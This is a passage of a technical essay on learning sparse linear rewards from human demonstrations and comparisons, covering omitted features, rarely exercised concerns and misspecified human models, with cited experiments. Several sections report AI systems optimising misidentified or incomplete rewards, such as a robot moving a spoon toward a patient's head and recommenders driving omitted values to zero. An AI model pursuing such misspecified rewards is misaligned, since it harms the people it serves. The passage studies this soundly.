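Thresholds raise the same difficulty. Suppose the person wants at least three coffees per shift and is happier still with six or more. No reward linear in the number of cups expresses this, but a list with a feature for "at least x cups" for every x needs only two nonzero weights. If "at least four cups" is regressed on those two features, the coefficients add up to exactly 1, because the prediction must be 0 below three cups and 1 at six or more. In a deterministic building with a fixed starting state, where H is the covariance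 of the feature totals, this puts every threshold between three and six on the boundary of the incoherence condition, whatever the distribution of cups. The L1 estimate then tends to replace the two large steps in reward with several smaller ones. If the person liked the third cup and disliked the sixth, the two contributions would partly cancel and the problem would disappear.

### When the list leaves something out

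The discussion so far has assumed that the available features include the relevant ones. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls specifying a complete feature set challenging and often unrealistic. The demonstrator may also perceive things that the recorded demonstrations don't contain. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a driver who thinks in terms of high-level features while the car has only cameras and distance sensors.

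The weight of an omitted feature moves to whatever resembles it. Let L be the listed features and m the omitted one. If the loss is approximately quadratic, an unpenalised fit with unlimited data gives

$$\hat\theta_L=\theta^*_L+H_{LL}^{-1}H_{Lm}\,\theta^*_m .$$

Suppose the person wants the robot to be quiet, with weight 1, but the log has no feature for noise. It records carpeted floors, which the person doesn't care about. If quietness and carpet each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, and carpet is uncorrelated with the other listed features, then carpet gets an apparent weight of 0.5. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.4. With more demonstrations, λ can shrink and the estimate converges to 0.5.

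Such a shift can also hide a real concern. If coffee has a true weight of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with an omitted feature of weight −1, its apparent weight is zero. If its true weight is 0.3, its apparent weight is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Omitting a single feature can also make a sparse reward look dense. If noise were omitted and had a covariance of 0.3 with each of ten uncorrelated listed features, all ten would get a weight of 0.3.

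In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage such correlations do. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons in each of three robot tasks, and gave the models all the information needed to infer the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

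| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards consistently scored the failing policies higher than the good ones, so poor optimisation didn't cause the failures. In the first task, the robot arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the models also received joint angles and velocities. Removing these irrelevant features improved performance drastically, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did. Exact recovery would have removed them automatically. But these were nonlinear models without an L1 penalty, so the experiment shows that having the right support helps, not whether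 L1 would have found it.

In the feeding task, the learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In most of the training data the spoon approached from the front, where signed and absolute distance are nearly equal. If the feature list contained only the signed distance, even a perfect selection method couldn't have prevented this failure. Tien and colleagues also find that hiding relevant features from the model makes misidentification worse.

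Several methods try to add the features missing from the list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), when the listed features can't explain a person's correction, the robot asks about the missing feature. The person then guides it from states where the feature is strongly present to states where it is absent. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) compares a demonstration with a worse trajectory, uses language to identify which feature would explain the difference, refits the reward, and repeats.

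A newer approach generates the list of features before collecting any data. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, to choose a small set of features and write code for them. The method then learns linear weights from choices between imagined trajectories, constructed by drawing each feature's total independently from a plausible range. Independent draws make the features uncorrelated, which helps satisfy the incoherence condition, but the method then selects the pairs it is most uncertain about, which could reintroduce correlations.

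Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had another language model label the comparisons from a realistic written description of the goal, then measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the true reward. For an insulin task that prioritised health, the learned reward scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly scored 0.27. For a pandemic task that weighed infections against strict regulations, both approaches ranked trajectories worse than chance, at −0.43 and −0.37. The experiments used three runs each and no human labellers, so it is still unclear whether people can judge imagined trajectories.

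The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate features, but generating thousands of candidates can still hurt recovery. A language model asked for many ways to describe quietness will produce near-duplicates, which make it harder to select the right one with an L1 penalty.

### Concerns that demonstrations seldom exercise

A feature can be on the list and still leave almost no trace in the record. Suppose that in a fraction q of shifts the robot can take either of two routes, which are equally good except that one passes a cabinet of solvents it might knock over. The person gives the risky route a weight of −w. With this weight set to zero, the model expects the risky route in q/2 of the shifts, so the size of the gradient is

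$$q\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}\right)<\frac q2 .$$

The gradient stays below q/2, where q is the fraction of shifts in which the choice arises, however strongly the person feels about the cabinet. If the choice arises in one shift in a hundred, any λ of 0.005 or more sets the feature's weight to zero. With 1,000 features and the same penalty on each, λ can be that small only after about 848,000 shifts, according to Hoeffding's inequality.

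A stronger preference makes the minimum-weight condition harder to meet. A person who strongly dislikes the risky route almost never takes it, so the feature hardly varies in the demonstrations. Raising its weight w from 1 to 5 makes the curvature for that feature about thirty times smaller, which makes the condition stricter.

A penalty adapted to rare features would help a lot. An indifferent person would take the risky route half the time when the choice arises, so the chance of never seeing it in 2,000 shifts is about 1 in 23,000. Its absence is therefore strong enough evidence that the person avoids it, even after allowing for 1,000 features. But the analyst has to set this penalty from a model of the building, because the feature's standard deviation in the record is zero. No penalty can help if the choice never arises.

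Sometimes the situation arises and the person simply fails to show what they want. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes at varying distances from a laptop, although they do care about the laptop. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

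$$\exp\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\theta_j\,\phi_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the attention the person pays to feature j. The demonstrations depend only on the product $b_j\theta_j$, so a feature the person neglected looks exactly like one they don't care about.

Merker and colleagues address this by having the robot ask about features that people seem to have neglected. To find these features, they use simulations to estimate how much each feature varies between demonstrations when someone attends to it and when they don't, since features that people actively control tend to vary little. The robot then says which features it is uncertain how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with those features in mind. They report significantly better reward recovery than with random questions or passive data collection, both in simulation and in a user study with a real robot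 arm.

The method considers every subset of features, so it has to start from a short list, which a language model provides by picking out the features that seem relevant to the task. The method also may not catch the solvent cabinet, because it treats low variation as a sign that the person controlled a feature carefully, and a feature that is always zero does not vary.

Comparisons can miss concerns in the same way. Movva and colleagues note that the data can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values if both responses in every pair express secular ones. This problem is easier to fix with comparisons, since developers can check how the responses differ before paying anyone to compare them.

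### The cost of an incomplete reward

Leaving out a concern matters most when a capable system optimises the reward that remains. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but every attribute uses up a shared resource. If the robot's optimisation converges to a final state, every attribute missing from its reward must be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resource to increase an attribute its reward includes.

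Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and optimises only the first two attributes. If it takes resources evenly from the other two, utility first rises to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1, when the first two attributes are at 7.07 and the others are at zero. Utility here is linear with equal weights, so a linear reward does not prevent the loss caused by leaving out attributes.

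The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any given utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the state far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Some attribute omitted from the reward must also be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level.

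Both conditions can fail. Suppose one unit of resource produces one unit of either of two attributes, which the person values at 2 and 1. A robot that maximises only the first keeps making the person better off, while one that maximises only the second makes them worse off without limit. If the demonstrations involve both attributes equally, an L1 penalty would tend to drop the second, which is harmless here.

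If each feature's total over a shift lies between −B and B, a planner that maximises the estimated reward achieves a return under the true reward that is at most $2B\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1$ below the best possible. With B = 1 and all other weights correct, omitting a weight of 0.05 reduces the return by at most 0.1 per shift, but omitting a weight of −100 on knocking over solvents could reduce it by 200. The penalty may set both weights to zero, because a concern that rarely comes into play can have a small gradient even when its weight is enormous.

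*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such gaps are unavoidable even with good engineering, much as contracts between people can't cover every eventuality. It is therefore important to be able to revise a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep gaining from an incomplete reward if they update it often enough, each time including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, those are the first two attributes at the start, and the person should stop or change the reward when all four reach 5. This method requires a robot that wastes no resources, doesn't change the world too quickly and lets the person intervene. Another remedy is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard if nobody knows what they are.

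A sparse reward has the advantage that a person can read it. Movva and colleagues showed three machine learning researchers 47 predictive features, and the researchers found all of them interpretable and rated 41 as helpful. Reading the features also revealed the preference against refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

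A feature that shouldn't be there is easier to spot than one that is missing. A reader may notice that a list of ten concerns omits solvents, but would be very unlikely to notice the omission among 300 small weights. However, a stand-in for a missing feature can look like a mistake. Someone might delete a weight of 0.5 on carpet, and the robot would then lose its only incentive to be quiet. It would be better to work out why carpet is on the list, add a feature for noise, and fit the reward again.

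## What happens to the recovered features when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Suppose the feature list is complete and the reward is linear and sparse, but the person isn't a soft-optimal expert. They may plan badly, act on false beliefs or care too little about the future. The estimated weights still converge as demonstrations accumulate, but not necessarily to the true weights.

### The best-fitting weights

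With unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, the estimate converges to the weights for which the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrated ones, however the person chooses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise these best-fitting weights as the ones, among all the weight vectors considered, whose soft-optimal trajectories have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's. They equal the true weights when the person is soft-optimal and the environment identifies the reward, but they can have a different support when the person is not soft-optimal.

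In the recovery proof, the problem enters through Δ, the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the model predicts at the true weights. Until now Δ contained only sampling error. With a wrong model it also contains a bias,

$$b=\phi(\pi_E)-\phi(\pi_{\theta^*}),$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the soft-optimal policy for the true weights. Sampling error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but b stays the same size. The general theorem needs the largest entry of Δ to be at most αλ/4, so λ can't safely fall below 4/α times the largest entry of b. If b is small, some λ may still satisfy all the conditions, and exact recovery then survives for features with large enough weights. But the analyst doesn't know b, and analysts normally lower λ as the data grow.

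Bias affects an irrelevant feature $j$ only through $b_j-a_j\cdot b_S$, the part of its bias that the relevant features can't account for. So a bias that only makes the person seem to like coffee more than they do doesn't change the support.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a similar result for paired comparisons. When people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it gives the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. To test this, they simulated choices among 16 items in two ways, one that follows the model and one that doesn't, with the same best-fitting scores in both.

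| | Error in scores, 128 → 131,072 comparisons | Error in choice probabilities (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 0.24 → 0.10 | 6.9 → 2.8 |
| Model wrong | 0.25 → 0.07 | 10.2 → 6.6 |

The estimator found its target about equally well in both cases. With the wrong model, though, the target itself doesn't reproduce the choices.

Because the fit averages over pairs, the best-fitting weights also depend on which pairs people saw. Suppose someone wants both coffee and mail but looks at mail only when two options tie on coffee. If the options in every pair differ in coffee, and mail varies independently of coffee, the choices never depend on mail, so the best-fitting weight on mail is zero. Adding some tied pairs makes that weight positive, although the person hasn't changed.

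### Impatience that looks like a preference

A wrong discount factor can add a feature to the support even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose a near coffee machine gives one cup immediately and a far machine gives two cups after five steps. The person puts weight 2 on each cup and no weight on visiting the near machine. Their discount factor is 0.87, which halves the value of anything five steps away, so both trips are worth 2. A soft-optimal person therefore makes each trip 46.8% of the time and leaves the robot at its dock 6.3% of the time.

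The analyst's model has no discounting. Let c be its weight on a cup and v its weight on visiting the near machine. Matching the behaviour requires 2c = 2 and c + v = 2, so both weights are 1. The fitted weights represent the person's impatience as a liking for the near machine. Because the fit is exact, no test on these demonstrations can reveal the error. A robot that optimised this reward would visit the near machine even when it was out of coffee.

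The features aren't to blame. With the correct discount factor, the weights are identifiable and the incoherence sum is 0.5, so the L1 penalty finds the right support. If the model instead multiplies the value of the delayed cups by d, the best-fitting weights are c = 1/d and v = 2 − 1/d:

| Assumed value of a cup after five steps, relative to now | Weight on cups | Weight on visiting the near machine |
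|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

A slightly wrong discount factor gives slightly wrong weights, and the weights get gradually worse as the error grows. But if λ is small enough, even a slight error makes exact recovery fail. If the analyst overestimates the person's impatience, the person seems to dislike the near machine.

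More data can make the recovered support less accurate. In the model without discounting, cups get a nonzero weight once λ falls below 0.405, and the near machine gets one once λ falls below 0.151. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each varying by at most 2 per trip, and the analyst sets λ to Hoeffding's bound on the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of trips grows. Ignoring the noise itself, the estimate has the right support between about 130 and 930 trips and the wrong support after that.

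### Which errors are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine exactly which errors the standard models are robust to, given unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if every reward that fits the resulting behaviour is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, rank all policies the same way.

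An analyst who assumes an optimal expert has no room for error under either version. One who assumes a soft-optimal expert and is wrong only about the noise level still gets the right ranking of policies. Someone whose entropy bonus has weight 2 instead of 1 behaves like a soft-optimal expert with all their weights halved, so the support and signs do not change. The only difference for exact recovery is that the minimum-weight condition is harder to meet, because a noisier person's weights appear smaller.

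A related model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value when all later choices are optimal. Learning with this model still recovers the right optimal policies if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. Many kinds of imperfect behavior meet this condition, but the recovered features can still be wrong, because two rewards with the same optimal policies can give nonzero weight to entirely different features.

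None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would still give similar optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not guaranteed when the reward can be any function. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated, and 1 means they rank policies in the opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the recovered reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

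The proof uses potential shaping, raising the reward for entering some intermediate state by γ₁x and lowering the reward for the next step by x. These changes cancel with discount factor γ₁, but with γ₂ they leave a difference of (γ₁ − γ₂)x. This difference can be arbitrarily large because x can be.

This worst case is less of a concern for a sparse linear reward. If the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.89, changing a trip's value by 1 requires x = 100. A bound on the L1 norm rules out such large cancelling rewards, and a short feature list may not be able to express them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results. The error in the coffee machine example would remain, however. It is proportional to the mistake but still puts a false feature in the support.

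The 2022 paper notes that a wrong discount factor may be harmless if the reward is so sparse that it is nonzero on only one transition. Skalse and Abate explain that the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal. That holds for deterministic transitions, but not if the robot must choose between a fast route that may fail and a slow one that won't. Sparsity in this theory also means few relevant features, not few rewarded transitions. The coffee reward has only one relevant feature, but the person can collect it at two machines with different delays.

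### Planning errors and false beliefs

People also misjudge what their actions will do. If someone wrongly believes that the lift is usually stuck, they avoid it, and a model that assumes their beliefs are accurate infers that they dislike lifts. The bias b then affects the weight of an irrelevant feature, and adjusting the weights on coffee and mail can't account for it.

Short-sighted planning can remove a relevant feature instead. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a grid with a small reward near the bottom and a larger one at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do so only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality underestimates the top reward. In an extreme case, every demonstration starts too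 far from the top reward for it to influence any choice. The top reward's best-fitting weight can then be zero, which violates the minimum-weight condition however much the person wants that reward.

Chan and colleagues inferred rewards in random decision problems and a driving task, either using the correct model of irrationality or always assuming Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than any difference between the types of irrationality did. Some types even made the reward easier to infer if the model included them.

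*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model is good enough. It proves that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any tolerance, there is a person whose behaviour is within that tolerance of the model in every state but whose true weights are very far from the estimate. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate weight vectors. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

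The good news is an upper bound. Suppose that the log-probability of every action, in every state, curves downwards in the weights at a rate of at least κ. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\kappa}\times\text{(average divergence between the person and the model)}.$$

The average is over the states the person visits, with the model evaluated at the true weights. If the right-hand side is small compared with the square of the smallest nonzero weight, deleting small estimated weights will usually recover the support even though the model is wrong.

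But the curvature assumption fails in the setting that matters most here. For a single soft-optimal choice, the curvature is the covariance of the features across the options. With three options, the covariance matrix has rank at most 2, so with hundreds of features κ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when the assumption should hold.

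Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, and used real human demonstrations. Small differences between how a person chose and how the model assumed they would choose didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is encouraging if the goal is a reward close to the true one, but even a small error can change which features have nonzero weights.

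### Unavailable options and deliberate lessons

The recovered features can also be wrong if the analyst is mistaken about which options were available. Suppose a robot can fetch coffee by the stairs or the lift, and the person values only the coffee, with weight 2. The lift is out of order throughout, but the analyst thinks it is working. The person sends the robot by the stairs 88% of the time and leaves it at its dock otherwise. With λ = 0.05 and unlimited data, the estimate gives coffee a weight of 1.53 and the lift a weight of −2.75. With λ = 0.01, the weights are 1.90 and −4.46. The false weight on the lift grows in magnitude without limit as λ falls towards zero, so deleting small weights can't remove it.

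The opposite mistake, leaving out an option the person has, may do no harm. Suppose the person, who values coffee at 2 and mail at 1, can also ask a colleague to bring coffee, which is worth 2 to them. If the analyst discards the occasions when they ask the colleague, the relative frequencies of the remaining choices still give the right weights. If those occasions are logged as the robot staying at its dock, the dock looks much better than it is. The estimated weights become −0.13 for coffee and −1.13 for mail, both with the wrong sign.

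This fits the results of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which compared different kinds of mistake about the available options. Some made no difference on average, while others were extremely harmful. The size of the mistake therefore matters less than whether it makes the person seem to reject an option they never had.

When people choose demonstrations in order to teach, how often they do something no longer reflects how much they value it. In the building where the robot can also cross the corridor empty-handed, suppose a person has weight 1 on each errand and 0 on the corridor. To show that corridors are harmless, they demonstrate coffee trips, mail trips and empty crossings 30% of the time each, and the dock 10%. The best-fitting weights are 0 for both errands and 1.10 for the corridor, so the recovered reward depends only on the feature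 the person was trying to rule out.

Another teacher might exaggerate their preferences by demonstrating 45% coffee trips, 45% mail trips and 5% for each of the other options. The estimated errand weights are then 2.20 instead of 1, but the support is correct and easier to find. So teaching can help or hurt recovery of the support, depending on whether the teacher demonstrates the options they prefer or those they would merely accept.

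### Demonstrators with different aims or skills

Pooling several people's demonstrations can produce a support that matches none of theirs. In the original one-decision building, suppose one person cares only about coffee and another only about mail, each with weight 2. Fitting each person separately with unlimited data and an L1 penalty recovers their weights as λ shrinks.

If both people contribute equally, the pooled record contains 44.7% coffee trips, 44.7% mail trips and 10.7% at the dock. A weight of 1.43 on each errand would explain this, but the L1 penalty again replaces them with the corridor alone, because the pooled best-fitting weights don't satisfy the exact requirement for L1 recovery, even though each person's weights do. In a building with two kinds of empty crossing, the pooled estimate would contain coffee and mail, which is a reasonable description of the group but still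 not of either person.

Fitting each person separately solves this if the log records who steered the robot and each person has supplied enough demonstrations.

People with the same aims may still differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible. It does not model how demonstrators' mistakes arise. From the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit, the method chooses one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy.

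Kim and colleagues prove that the rewards not ruled out by the demonstrations can determine the optimal behaviour even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators' skills together cover the task. They also construct cases where a constant error remains both for a maximum-entropy model with a separate noise level for each person and for a method that learns from rankings of demonstrators.

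One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and supplied 100 trajectories. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible rewards | 0.389 | 0.043 |
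| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method barely improved, because it fitted what the demonstrators usually did, and each portal was used by only one demonstrator. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

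These results concern optimality, the weakest of the four senses of recovery, and we can infer little from them about the support. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. Every candidate then has the same L1 norm, so an L1 penalty on these rewards would not favor one over another.

The method also depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it satisfies any limits. The set of rewards that satisfy the limits is therefore never empty, even when demonstrators have conflicting aims, so the method wouldn't flag the conflict.

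### Guarantees for the wrong target

Some guarantees still hold when the model is wrong, though for a different quantity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast-rates theorem applies to any expert, but it bounds the distance to the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones. It also shows that the learned policy's divergence from the expert is at most a constant times the smallest possible divergence, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. That may be enough for someone who only wants to imitate the expert.

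The argument for exact recovery adapts in the same way. The bias is zero by definition at the best-fitting weights, so the same proof can show that the L1 penalty identifies which of those weights are nonzero. But the best-fitting weights needn't be sparse, because many irrelevant features may each get a small weight that accounts for part of the person's bias. If the number of nonzero weights rises from 2 to 50, the factor k² in the sufficient number of demonstrations grows 625-fold. Even with that many demonstrations, the method recovers the features that make a wrong model fit best, which may include irrelevant ones.

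### Learning the bias as well as the reward

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the person's biases together with the reward, but one dataset usually can't separate them. For the two coffee machines, every assumed delay factor between 0.5 and 1 fits perfectly and gives weights with an L1 norm of exactly 2. The L1 penalty therefore can't distinguish an impatient person who likes coffee from a patient one who also likes the near machine. Choosing the explanation with the fewest features would select the impatient person, which is right here but would be wrong for someone who really did like the near machine.

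Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general result about this problem. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a reward and a behavioural model from one dataset. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

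Observing several tasks can still help if the analyst knows the form of the bias. Suppose that in a second building the far machine takes ten steps to reach instead of five. Its two cups are then worth only 1 to the person, who chooses the far machine 24.5% of the time and the near machine 66.5%. The model without discounting still predicts 46.8% for each, so it no longer fits. Choices in both buildings determine the discount factor and both weights, and the estimate correctly gives the near machine a weight of zero.

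This relies on the person discounting by a constant factor per step. Suppose they instead divide the value of a cup by 1 + 0.2t after t steps, which is called hyperbolic discounting. A cup is then worth half as much after five steps and a third as much after ten. A constant-factor model still fits both buildings perfectly, but with a weight of 1.5 on cups and 0.5 on the near machine. A third building with a 15-step delay would reveal the mistake, but the model would underpredict the share of far trips there by only two percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 3,500 trips.

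The analyst may be able to resolve this sooner by asking the person to compare one cup from the near machine with one from elsewhere, both available immediately. Delay doesn't affect that choice, so a consistent preference for the near machine would be evidence that the person really likes it. Comparisons have biases too, but not necessarily the same ones.
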